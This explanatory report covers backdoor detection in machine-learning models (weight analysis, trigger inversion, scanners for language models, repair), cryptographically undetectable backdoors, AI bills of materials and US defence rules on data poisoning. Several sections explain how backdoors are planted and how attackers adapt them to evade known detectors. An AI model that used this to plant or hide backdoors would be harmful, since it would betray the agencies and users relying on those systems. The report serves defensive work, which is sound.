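Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running it. ICSI's version is typical:

1. Collect many models already known to be clean or backdoored.
2. For each layer of each model, calculate simple statistics, such as the largest, smallest and average weight, and some measures of how the weights relate to one another.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from these statistics.
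4. Apply the classifier to the suspect model.

A team at the University of California, San Diego, found a simpler sign of a backdoor in some image classifiers. The last layer of these classifiers has a row of weights for each class. A backdoor that sends every picture with the trigger to one class tends to leave unusually large positive weights in that class's row, so an investigator can add up each row and check whether one total stands out.

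Networks are hard to compare because the order of their neurons is arbitrary, so two that behave identically can have their weights listed in different orders. One TrojAI method sorted the weights before comparing them, which raised its AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on classifiers of handwritten digits that had started from different random weights. But sorting also discards each weight's position, and it cut the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 on one group of fine-tuned models, which were already lined up because they shared a starting point.

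Weight analysis is fast once someone has trained the classifier. ICSI's program checked a whole set of malware detectors in about ten minutes. Its accuracy fell as models grew, because in a large network an attacker's changes can spread across many weights, altering each only slightly. The method also produces only a probability, so the agency has no trigger to test and nothing to show a supplier who denies the accusation.

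### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from its answers. For an image classifier, the search looks roughly like this:

1. Pick two classes, such as stop signs and speed-limit signs, and put a random patch on some clean pictures of stop signs.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would push the model towards answering "speed limit".
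3. Change the pixels in that direction and repeat, with a penalty for large patches, until the search finds the smallest one that works.
4. Do the same for other pairs of classes. If a tiny patch works on nearly every picture for one pair and for no other, the model is suspicious.

A model with 100 classes has 9,900 ordered pairs of classes, so searching them all is slow. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the search time by 62 to 99 percent by concentrating on the classes that looked most promising as the search progressed. Object detectors take even longer to search because the scanner must also consider many possible boxes in each picture. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, while NIST allowed ten minutes. The same team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds. In a test on 594 object detectors, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with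 0.61 for methods adapted from image classifiers.

Text requires a different search method from images, because a program cannot change a word by small amounts as it can a pixel. The Purdue researchers searched over weighted mixtures of words and gradually forced each mixture towards a single word. For large language models, they searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of the sentence strongly predicts the next. Their scanner, BAIT, tries every word in the model's vocabulary as the start of an answer to ordinary questions, and checks whether the model then gives unusually high probability to the words that follow.

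An investigator can test a reconstructed trigger by showing it to the model. Even a trigger that works does not prove sabotage, because clean models have weaknesses too. A model whose training images show cows only on grass may associate grass with cows, and Reese and colleagues call an exploitable shortcut like this a "natural trojan". The Purdue team found that some patches could fool clean object detectors more than half the time. An agency deciding whether to install the vehicle detector need not care whether a weakness was planted, since a patch that hides trucks is dangerous either way, but the difference would matter a great deal if the agency wanted to blacklist the supplier.

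### Where the detectors did well and badly

For seven of the rounds, the table gives the best AUC listed in the final report's chapters on the two methods. Different teams produced the scores, so small differences mean little.

| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Text models, three tasks (January 2022) | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors (August 2022) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
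| Image classifiers (September 2022) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors (February 2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detectors (November 2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers (February 2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models (April 2024) | None listed | 1.00 |

The two rounds of object detectors are the most instructive for an agency with satellite images. The 2022 round used two model designs and one dataset, and both weight analysis and trigger inversion did well. The 2023 round was more varied, and weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.52, barely better than chance, while trigger inversion still did well.

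The perfect score for language models is probably the weakest result in the table, because NIST tested the detectors on only 12 models and the backdoors were easy to find. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", which the model had seen so often in training that it supplied the last two words when given "mercury". NIST later built harder examples, in which the model answered the question properly and then began advertising an invented product. The wording of the advertisement changed each time, which makes searching for one fixed sentence much less effective. Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that traditional detection methods cannot cope with the number of possible inputs.

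### Whether the results carry over to an unknown attacker

NIST tested how specialised the detectors had become by running some of them on rounds they were not designed for. A detector from Arm's team did well on the image classifiers from December 2020 but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021, even though all three rounds came from the same organisation and involved the same task. Another group's detectors generalised better with each round, presumably because the group had seen more kinds of backdoor by then.

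That is discouraging for an agency, which has no labelled collection of models poisoned by a foreign intelligence service. It could make its own, as NIST did, but it would have to guess how the attacker works. Attackers can keep adjusting a backdoor until the known detectors miss it, because IARPA made its datasets public and the teams published many of their methods. Researchers at Indiana University, who were part of the programme, showed how with a technique called GRASP. Trigger inversion searches for the trigger step by step, and GRASP changes the model so that those steps no longer lead to it, without weakening the backdoor.

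Detection is much easier with a clean original to compare against, because subtracting its weights from the suspect model's leaves only the changes to study. The comparison would not expose a backdoor that the original maker planted.

TrojAI's researchers also tried their methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". This is the closest thing to a published survey of real models and deserves some weight, though it would deserve more if the detectors had been better at recognising unfamiliar backdoors.

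### Scanners for language models

The most prominent recent tool is Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which needs access to the model's weights but not to any training data. Language models tend to memorise unusual text, including poisoned examples that contain the trigger, so a backdoored model may reproduce the trigger when it generates text freely. The scanner collects this output and tries to reconstruct a working trigger from it, without prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

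*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner identified 36 of the 41 (88 percent) whose backdoor produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On six models trained to write insecure code, a more variable behaviour, it found a working trigger in most but not all. It may miss triggers that depend on context, or triggers for which the attacker trained the model to ignore near misses.

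Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 13 correctly.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by a style of writing rather than a particular phrase. The style was obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times. Only one of the texts was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. They were promoting a rival method and tested only the sampling step of Microsoft's scanner. Still, it makes sense that a model would memorise a phrase more readily than a style of writing.

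Some researchers have returned to examining model weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presents a formula that uses a fine-tuned model's parameters to identify the token most likely to belong to a trigger. Khilar fixed the formula before creating the test cases, and it identified a correct token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two small models. Khilar then trained eight more models with a penalty designed to defeat the formula. It failed on them, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, but few papers on detection report so frankly how their method performs when the attacker knows it.

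An agency could also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple classifier used a backdoored model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99 and no information about the trigger. The researchers had built those models for the experiments, so the score may overstate how well the method works, but a monitor has the advantage of already running when the real trigger appears.

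### Removing a backdoor

An agency that finds a backdoor can discard the model, which is the safest course if it has a replacement. Otherwise it might try to repair the model. TrojAI's teams retrained models on clean data, removed neurons that responded to the trigger, or filtered the models' inputs. One method, SEAM, retrains the model on clean examples with random labels to erase both what it learned about its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small clean sample. Boston University's team blurred images to remove small, sharp triggers. Blurring might not suit the vehicle detector, because a car in xView's images is only about 15 pixels long and heavy blurring could remove it along with the trigger.

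NIST scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack's success that a method removed by the share of the model's ability that it preserved. A repair that halved the attack's success without reducing the model's ability would score 0.5. On image classifiers, an SRI method scored at least 0.94, but SRI had trained it on 288 similar models, half of them backdoored. On language models, the top entry on a December 2024 leaderboard scored 0.52, not far above the 0.45 scored by an entry under the name of NIST's own example code.

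Repairs also do some harm to clean models. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that a defender cannot be sure a repaired model is clean.

### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

The obstacles so far have been practical, and better detectors might overcome them. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael P. Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors would defeat any detector that runs in a realistic amount of time. They imagine a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a client.

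The contractor could take a clean model and add a check for a digital signature, like those that publishers can put on model files. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the contractor's chosen answer, and otherwise it answers as before. Only the contractor has the secret key needed to sign inputs. A client who tests the model by asking it questions will never find an input that exposes the backdoor unless they can forge a signature, which banks and software companies already rely on nobody being able to do.

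A client who holds the weights might notice the signature check, so the four researchers devised a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The contractor follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that go into it. The client could tell these from genuine random numbers only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. The proof covers simple networks in which training leaves the random first layer unchanged. Nobody has extended it to a modern language model or object detector.

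The theorem rules out a scanner that could certify any model as clean, but the backdoors attackers actually plant may still be easy to find. The attack it describes requires control over how the model is built or trained, so someone who can only poison web pages cannot carry it out. The attacker must also deliver the trigger with great precision. That is feasible in a digital document, but a mark on a roof reaches the model through haze, a camera and image compression, any of which could spoil a signature.

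The theorem also doesn't rule out disabling a backdoor that nobody can find. For instance, adding a little random noise to every input might break a signature. Reese and colleagues cite Goldwasser's work as one reason TrojAI turned to mitigation in its later years.

### One bad model in a thousand

Even a good detector gives misleading results when backdoors are rare. Suppose that an agency scans 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor. Its detector catches 95 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. On average, the scan comes out like this:

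| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Clean | 49.95 | 949.05 | 999 |
| All models | 50.9 | 949.1 | 1,000 |

The detector flags about 51 models, and about one of them has a backdoor, so a flagged model is still 98 percent likely to be clean. In a TrojAI round, where half the models had backdoors, the same detector would have flagged 500 out of 1,000 models and been right about 475. Nobody knows what proportion of models in circulation have backdoors, but it is surely much closer to one in a thousand than to half.

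The assumed error rates are realistic, perhaps generous. *TokenScanner* (2026), which looks for backdoors in small add-ons to image generators, caught 96.55 percent of the backdoored add-ons and wrongly flagged 10.95 percent of the clean ones. In the example above, it would flag about 110 models. Even at the assumed 5 percent rate, scanning all 3 million models on Hugging Face would produce about 150,000 false alarms.

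A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. With the same error rates, it would cut the 51 flagged models to three or four, and roughly one in four of those would have a backdoor. But a natural weakness in a clean model could easily trigger both detectors. For half the models flagged by a single scan to have backdoors, the scan's false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 1,000. Showing that a scanner is that accurate would require testing it on around 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. TrojAI produced enough small models for such a test, but fewer than 200 language models.

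In theory, a pass is more informative. It lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. But this assumes that the detector catches 95 percent of backdoors, a rate measured on kinds its makers knew about. If it caught only 20 percent of an unfamiliar attacker's backdoors, a pass would lower the chance only to about one in 1,200.

Scanning a few models chosen for a reason works better than scanning everything. If the agency could narrow its search to 20 models from publishers it had reason to distrust, and the bad one was among them, the same detector would flag about two models, including the bad one. To make that shortlist, the agency would have to know where its models came from.

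## Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a formal list of the components in a piece of software and how they relate. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models and datasets. If somebody reported a poisoned dataset, an agency with an accurate AIBOM for each of its systems could search those lists for it. Without AIBOMs, the agency would have to ask every contractor, and contractors struggled to say where they were using even a product as well known as Claude.

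### How the SBOM arose

In 2018, the US Commerce Department began bringing together experts from different industries to agree on what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain. In May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds operation came to light, President Biden gave the department 60 days to publish a minimum list. The resulting report, *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), set out seven facts to record about each component: its supplier, its name, its version, any other unique identifiers, which larger component includes it, who wrote the entry, and when.

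The list had to be machine-readable, since a large product can have thousands of components. Authors also had to mark "known unknowns" to distinguish components with no further parts from those whose parts nobody had checked. The distinction matters most to a buyer who wants to "prove the negative" by showing that a faulty component is nowhere on its network, because that requires a complete or nearly complete list.

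The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner bodies from the US and abroad replaced the list in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds a hash and a licence for each component, and asks authors to distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding. It also covers AI software but lets authors leave out files that are not code. Model weights and training images are arguably not code, so a supplier could follow the new list and mention neither. For fields specific to AI, CISA refers readers to a separate G7 document.

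### The G7's "SBOM for AI"

That document, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, came out in May 2026. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven G7 countries wrote it with the European Commission, as the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group. They had already published an outline, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is hosted by the German agency, BSI. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency, ANSSI, describes the document as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from such a list, and expects it to change as AI develops.

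The document groups its elements into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AIBOM itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The finished product, its components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the product |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset used during a model's life |
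| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the product |
| Security properties | 4 | Safeguards, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and measures such as speed and uptime |

An AI bill of materials should list each model's name, identifier, version, producer, licence and hash, and describe how the producer trained it. For each dataset, the main element is provenance, which covers where the data came from, who created the dataset, and how they collected, processed and labelled it. Other elements are the dataset's hash, its licence and whether it contains personal, copyrighted or national-security data.

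An agency tracing poisoned data needs to know which datasets went into a model and which earlier models it was derived from. The G7 document includes lineage only as one part of a broad "model description", alongside the model's capabilities and limitations, and none of its 13 model elements is specifically for the names of the training datasets. An author could link a model to its datasets through the general element for dependencies, but that element is defined in terms of software components. A supplier could therefore fill in every element and still produce a file that a computer could not use to connect a dataset to the models trained on it.

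Nobody has to use the document at all. Its authors write that the elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation.

### An AIBOM for the vehicle detector

Suppose that the contractor who built the imaginary vehicle detector fills in an AIBOM for it. The contractor downloaded a pretrained model from a hub and fine-tuned it on xView. The model's publisher described its training data only as "public images". The most important entries might look like this:

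| | Finished detector | Pretrained model | xView |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | The contractor | A university laboratory | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and partners |
| Obtained from | The contractor | A model hub | The dataset's website |
| Version | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2018 release |
| Hash | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Derived from | The pretrained model | Unknown | No earlier dataset |
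| Training data | xView | Unknown | Not applicable |
| Licence | Commercial | Open source | No commercial use |

An ordinary SBOM would accompany the table and list the detector's code, including PyTorch and the packages that PyTorch needs.

The licence row is already useful because it would prompt the agency to ask whether the contractor had permission to build a product on xView.

### Searching for a poisoned dataset

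Now suppose that xView's makers announce that an intruder removed the boxes around one type of truck from the copy on their website. The agency has AIBOMs for four imaginary systems and runs the following search:

1. Find every dataset entry that matches the bad copy of xView by name and version, or by hash. Add every dataset derived from it.
2. Find every model trained on one of those datasets, and every later model derived from such a model.
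3. List the systems that contain any of these models.
4. Among the remaining systems, list those with a training-data or lineage entry marked "unknown" or "withheld".

The last two columns show the results for xView and for a similar search about ImageNet.

| System | Fine-tuning data | Pretrained model's data | If xView is poisoned | If ImageNet is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detector | xView | Unknown | Affected | Cannot tell |
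| Aircraft detector | An extract of xView | ImageNet | Affected | Affected |
| Ship detector | The agency's own | ImageNet | Not affected | Affected |
| Damage mapper | The agency's own | Unknown | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The search finds the vehicle detector at once because the contractor recorded its choice of xView. It finds the aircraft detector only through the link from the extract to the original. Cropping pictures out of xView, as the maker of the extract on Hugging Face did, creates new files with new hashes, so a search by hash alone would miss them.

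The damage mapper is difficult to assess because its pretrained model might have been trained on xView, ImageNet or any other "public images". Its AIBOM doesn't list xView, so an agency that skipped step 4 would wrongly conclude that the system was safe. The agency can ask the model's publisher, but if the publisher kept no record, the agency would have to test the model's behaviour or replace it.

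"Affected" means only that the bad data went into the system. A few hundred missing boxes might have changed the detector a great deal or hardly at all, and the agency would need to test it on photographs of that type of truck to find out. Still, the agency could use the AIBOM to decide which of its systems to test first.

An AIBOM is thus likely to work best for the data a contractor chose for fine-tuning and worst for the pretrained model being fine-tuned. This is unfortunate because many more systems share a popular pretrained model than share one contractor's fine-tuning data.

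### What a matching hash proves

If the hash of the agency's copy of xView matches the one in the AIBOM, the agency has the same file that the contractor listed. Like any hash check, however, this one would not detect any change the intruder made before the contractor computed the hash.

The US Department of Commerce suggested comparing a component's hash with that of "a known, trusted version". That trust has to come from something other than the hash, such as an inspection of the data or confidence in the people who made it. Once investigators have identified a bad file, they can also use its hash to find other copies of it.

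For a dataset of image links, such as LAION-5B, an AIBOM would need a hash of the downloaded pictures as well as a hash of the list of links. The G7 document gives the hash of "the dataset file" as its example, and for LAION-5B that file is the list of links. Its hash would stay the same if an attacker bought an expired domain and changed the pictures hosted there.

### Friedman and Leiserson's shorter list

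A month after the G7 document appeared, *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argued that the document did not set a real minimum. Allan Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, and Nick Leiserson has worked on technology policy at the White House and in Congress. They wrote the memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

Friedman and Leiserson object that a list of 48 optional fields sets no minimum for suppliers. (The G7 document's own lists add up to 50.) The 2021 elements, by contrast, were those the Commerce Department considered necessary for an SBOM to serve its purpose. They also find some of the G7 fields too open-ended. Two suppliers asked to describe their "security controls" could give answers that nobody could compare, let alone process automatically. They complain, too, that the G7 agencies drew up the list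 without the open consultation that had won industry's support for the SBOM.

The G7 document's vagueness is a more serious problem than its optional fields. A voluntary list can still define what a complete AIBOM contains, and the document suggests that every AIBOM include all its elements. The Commerce Department also said that its own elements should not be read as new federal requirements. But for several elements, the G7 document's examples accept a link to a web page, so a supplier could appear to comply without giving a buyer anything to search.

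Friedman and Leiserson propose 21 fields as a starting point for discussion:

- **Datasets (12):** name, version or date, location, integrity reference (usually a hash), sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator, origin, lineage, country of origin and processing history.
- **Models (9):** name, identifiers, version, supplier, origin, lineage, licence, integrity reference and supporting documentation.

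This list is better suited to finding poisoned data. Models and datasets each have a separate field for lineage. A model's supplier is listed separately from its origin, so an American company that resold a DeepSeek model under a new name would have to list DeepSeek as the origin. The G7 document has no element for a dataset's country of origin. The shorter list omits performance figures and postpones security controls and intended uses until people agree on how to describe them.

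Friedman and Leiserson concede that four of the list's dataset fields (origin, lineage, country of origin and processing history) need more work before suppliers can report them consistently. An agency would rely on all of these except country of origin to trace poisoned data. The list also has no explicit field for the datasets behind each model, although the memo says that an AIBOM should cover datasets used for training and fine-tuning. Whoever turns the list into a standard should probably add one.

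### What buyers and suppliers should do

In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson recommend that buyers and suppliers move together. They think that waiting for an agreed standard might take too long if no customer is demanding AIBOMs. But if governments demanded them immediately, each might ask for something different, and suppliers would oppose the whole idea.

For buyers, the steps are:

1. Require each contractor to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets and services in its AI products, in whatever form it likes.
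2. Require it to use the inventory when a new threat appears, by finding out whether its products are affected and how to fix them.
3. Require it to answer questions about particular components or sources, and to record what it does not know.
4. Once a standard exists, require an AIBOM with every product.

The early steps have precedents. The payment-card industry already requires an inventory of third-party components in the custom software that handles card data. US law requires government contractors to certify that they use no hardware components from three named Chinese companies.

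Suppliers would join model developers, cloud companies, researchers and government agencies in a working group to agree on the minimum fields. They would start with information they can obtain and avoid components that lack even basic identification. Friedman and Leiserson want a neutral non-profit organisation to run the group. Their own institute is one, so it might benefit from the arrangement.

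The memo's sample legislation would allow 540 days to finish the list of fields and another 180 to write it into procurement rules. For those almost two years, agencies would depend on their contractors' private inventories. Friedman and Leiserson admit that at this stage the buyer has to trust a contractor's statement that a good inventory exists, but they think contract law and penalties for false claims would reduce the risk.

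### SPDX, CycloneDX and the quality of real AIBOMs

Suppliers mostly write SBOMs in one of two file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX, which is also an ISO standard. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and the standards body Ecma publishes it. Both can now describe models and datasets, including their provenance, lineage and licences, although they encode this information differently. Older versions may not be enough, because BSI (2025) raised the minimum versions in its technical guidelines for ordinary SBOMs to SPDX 3.0.1 and CycloneDX 1.6.

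*Minimum Elements*, a software developer's proposal for automatically scoring AIBOMs, shows what a CycloneDX file might look like. The model is a component of type "machine-learning-model", with its training methods in an attached model card, and each training dataset is a component of type "data". A program can read these entries much more easily than prose.

The information a supplier puts in the file matters far more than the file's format, and an agency has little reason to insist on one format. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that works with the others, and tools exist to convert between formats.

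Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how complete real AIBOMs are. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to compile them internally, but the documents are private. The history of ordinary SBOMs gives some reason for caution. A year after the Commerce Department published its minimum elements, the blogger Tom Alrich estimated that the software industry had "totally ignored" 80 to 90 percent of them, though this was his opinion and not a survey result (Alrich 2022). CISA, which promotes SBOMs, now considers their data good enough for buyers to expect accuracy, but it gives no figures.

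An automatic score can measure how many fields a supplier has filled in, but not whether the answers are true, so a supplier who honestly wrote "unknown" could score worse than one who guessed.

### Trade secrets, false assurance and help for attackers

Many suppliers would refuse to fill in the most important fields. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and the lineage of their models as trade secrets. They would keep the fields and require suppliers to state openly that the information is missing. CISA's distinction between "unknown" and "withheld" is useful because an agency can press a supplier for a record it is withholding but not for one it never kept. CISA also says buyers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential information.

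A supplier that would not publish a full list might still answer a narrow question from an agency, such as whether a model's training data included a certain version of xView. The agency could have an independent assessor check the answer. The agency's bargaining power would depend on having other suppliers to choose from, and in early 2026 the Defense Department had only one AI company on its classified networks.

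A completed AIBOM could make a product look safer than it is. Every entry could be accurate even if the model's maker had planted a backdoor. A digital signature on the AIBOM would not show that its entries were true. Buyers of ordinary software can use analysis tools to look for components that the supplier left out, but there is no comparably reliable way to identify a model's training datasets from its weights.

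Friedman and Leiserson reply that a mismatch between an AIBOM and the product can be an obvious breach of contract, which gives suppliers a reason to be honest. I expect this would work on an ordinary company that wants to keep its customers, but it would do little to stop a saboteur inside that company or a publisher on a model hub who has no contract with the agency.

They also accept that an AIBOM describes what a system is built from, not everything it encounters in use. If an analyst's chatbot retrieves a Pravda article from the live web, no AIBOM will list the article.

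Detailed lists of components could also help attackers. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the vehicle detector's AIBOM would learn which dataset to poison before the next version and which code libraries to search for flaws. Suppliers can limit this risk by giving AIBOMs only to customers, and agencies can store them on a closed network.

The risk is greater if a government combines AIBOMs from many agencies. The combined records would show whether 20 agencies depended on the same dataset, which no agency could discover from its own records. They would also show an attacker where a single act of sabotage would do the most damage. The Commerce Department left the pooling of SBOMs out of its 2021 document. Pooling seems worthwhile if the government classifies the result. Without pooled records, the government cannot tell which of its systems depend on ImageNet, but an attacker can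 already guess that the dataset is a good target because it is popular.

### The 2026 change in US policy

Cost has influenced American policy more than any other objection. A supplier must update its SBOM with every release, and an agency needs staff and software to use it. On 23 January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget withdrew two Biden-era memoranda on software security. Its director wrote in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) that the earlier policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real security.

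The earlier policy required agencies to collect statements from software producers about the producers' security practices, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Agencies may still ask for these statements but no longer have to. They also have more freedom to decide whether to require SBOMs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). An agency may contractually require a producer to supply a current SBOM on request, and for a cloud service the SBOM should describe the software actually running. Every agency must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware.

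Vought's memorandum contains no figures for the burden or for the benefits of removing it. The criticism of paperwork is plausible, because a supplier's statement about its own practices does little to verify them. An SBOM is more useful than such a statement, because an agency can search it after an incident. The new policy might not save suppliers money. If each agency writes its own requirements, suppliers will have to answer similar questions in different forms, as Friedman and Leiserson fear will happen with AIBOMs.

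The memorandum mentions neither models nor datasets. An agency could therefore have the complete inventory of software and hardware that the policy requires and still have no record that its vehicle detector was trained on xView. Congress has dealt separately with the security of AI in defence contracts.

### The EU's documentation duties

The EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Friedman and Leiserson's summary, Annex IV requires technical documentation of a system's architecture, software components, training methods, training datasets, data provenance and testing. The Act does not require an AIBOM as such, but a supplier that had one would already have much of the necessary information. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the G7's voluntary guidance could help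 companies meet some of the Act's obligations, which the law firm described in June as binding once they take effect.

Defence agencies cannot rely on these duties for their own systems. Article 2 of the Act excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses it. A European army that bought the vehicle detector as a purely military product would get only the documentation its contract required.

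Because of the word "exclusively", the contractor could not use the military exclusion for the product as a whole if it also sold the detector to police forces. If the police use counted as high-risk, the contractor would have to document the training data, and the army could ask for the same documents in its contract. The contractor would still have to find out what the university laboratory had meant by "public images".

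## Data poisoning in US defence procurement law

Congress has begun to make AI security a condition of selling to the military. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which also banned DeepSeek, became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Defense Department to secure the AI it uses. Section 1513 requires it to write security rules for the contractors who supply that AI, and those rules must address data poisoning, among other risks.

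### What Sections 1512 and 1513 require

Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to adopt a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires the policy to address threats including model tampering, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", such as the malicious pickle files on Hugging Face. Data poisoning is not listed by name, though it presumably counts as a supply-chain attack.

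The Secretary also had to review how well the department's existing practices work, and to report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must cover AI software that staff use without authorisation and models from companies based in "foreign countries of concern".

Section 1513 is more explicit about data. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary must develop a security framework that covers supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks". The framework applies to every AI system the department acquires and to all the components involved in developing it, explicitly including source code, model weights and the data used in development. For the imaginary vehicle detector, that would include xView, the pretrained model's weights and, on a natural reading, the "public images" the university laboratory trained it on.

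The Secretary must amend the department's purchasing rules or "take other similar action" to make contractors follow the framework, which is not binding by itself. The duty applies to "covered entities", which are organisations that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. The rules must be narrowly tailored, so a company that only hosts a model should not have the same duties as the one that trained it.

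The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, because these may interest hackers most. This makes sense for preventing theft, since a leading model's weights are worth stealing, but it is a poor guide to which systems need protection from poisoning. Nobody would bother to steal the vehicle detector, which is a modest program, but an enemy who could make it overlook trucks would gain a great deal. Section 1513 leaves room for such cases because it calls for protection proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause.

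### Whether a contract can reach a dataset's maker

Section 1513 covers the vehicle detector's training data but not necessarily the people who made it. The university laboratory put its pretrained model online for anyone to download. If the laboratory has no agreement with the department, it is not a covered entity, and no rule under Section 1513 can require it to keep records, correct its data or warn anybody about a fault.

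Defence purchasing rules can extend to subcontractors through "flow-down", which requires each contractor to put the same duty into its subcontracts. The department's existing cybersecurity certification uses flow-down. Under the rule published in the Federal Register (2025), subcontractors must submit their own self-assessments and affirm that they still comply. But flow-down depends on a signed contract at every step, so it does not bind the publisher of a free download. A dataset's licence does little to fill this gap, because it usually sets conditions for the user without guaranteeing anything about the data.

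The certification rule also exempts purchases solely of commercial off-the-shelf products. If the AI rules copied that exemption, the department could buy an off-the-shelf detector without anyone being required to check its data. Section 1513 neither contains such an exemption nor forbids one.

In practice, then, the duty has to fall on the contractor who chooses the data. The rules could require the vehicle detector's contractor to:

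1. Keep the exact copy of every dataset it used, with a hash.
2. Record where each dataset and pretrained model came from, and mark anything it could not find out.
3. Check the data for signs of tampering before training.
4. Scan the finished model for backdoors.
5. Tell the department promptly if it learns of a fault in any component.

The contractor could do all of this for xView. But it has no training data to keep or check for the pretrained model, and the laboratory doesn't have to answer its questions. The contractor could look for a better-documented model, or disclose the gap and let the department decide. It could also pay the laboratory to sign a contract, which would allow the rules to apply to the laboratory.

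Paying a data supplier to sign a contract will not always work. An organisation as small as Common Crawl may not want to fill in security forms for every defence contractor that uses its archive. A rule allowing only data from suppliers willing to sign would favour a few large vendors. The department would then have someone to hold responsible for a fault, but more of its systems might depend on the same source.

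xView itself is an exception, because two parts of the Defense Department helped to make it, and the Secretary can simply order them to publish hashes and protect the official copy. For datasets made by outsiders, the government's best lever may be money. Lohn recommended paying for basic security repairs to shared resources, and a grant can come with conditions that a purchasing rule could never impose on a stranger.

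### The deadlines and what has been delivered

Section 1533 of the act, which creates a team to assess AI models, adds several more deadlines.

| Deadline | What the department must do | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team | 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | Adopt an AI security policy for the department | 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | Give Congress a status update on the contractor framework | 1513 |
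| 31 August 2026 | Report to Congress on current security practices | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose lead organisations for different uses of AI | 1533 |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish a standard method of assessing models | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems | 1533 |
| None | Finish the contractor framework and write it into purchasing rules | 1513 |

The last row matters most for data poisoning. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that Section 1513 requires the department to plan its own timetable but sets no date for the framework or the contractor rules. The Secretary could have met the June deadline by telling Congress that work had started.

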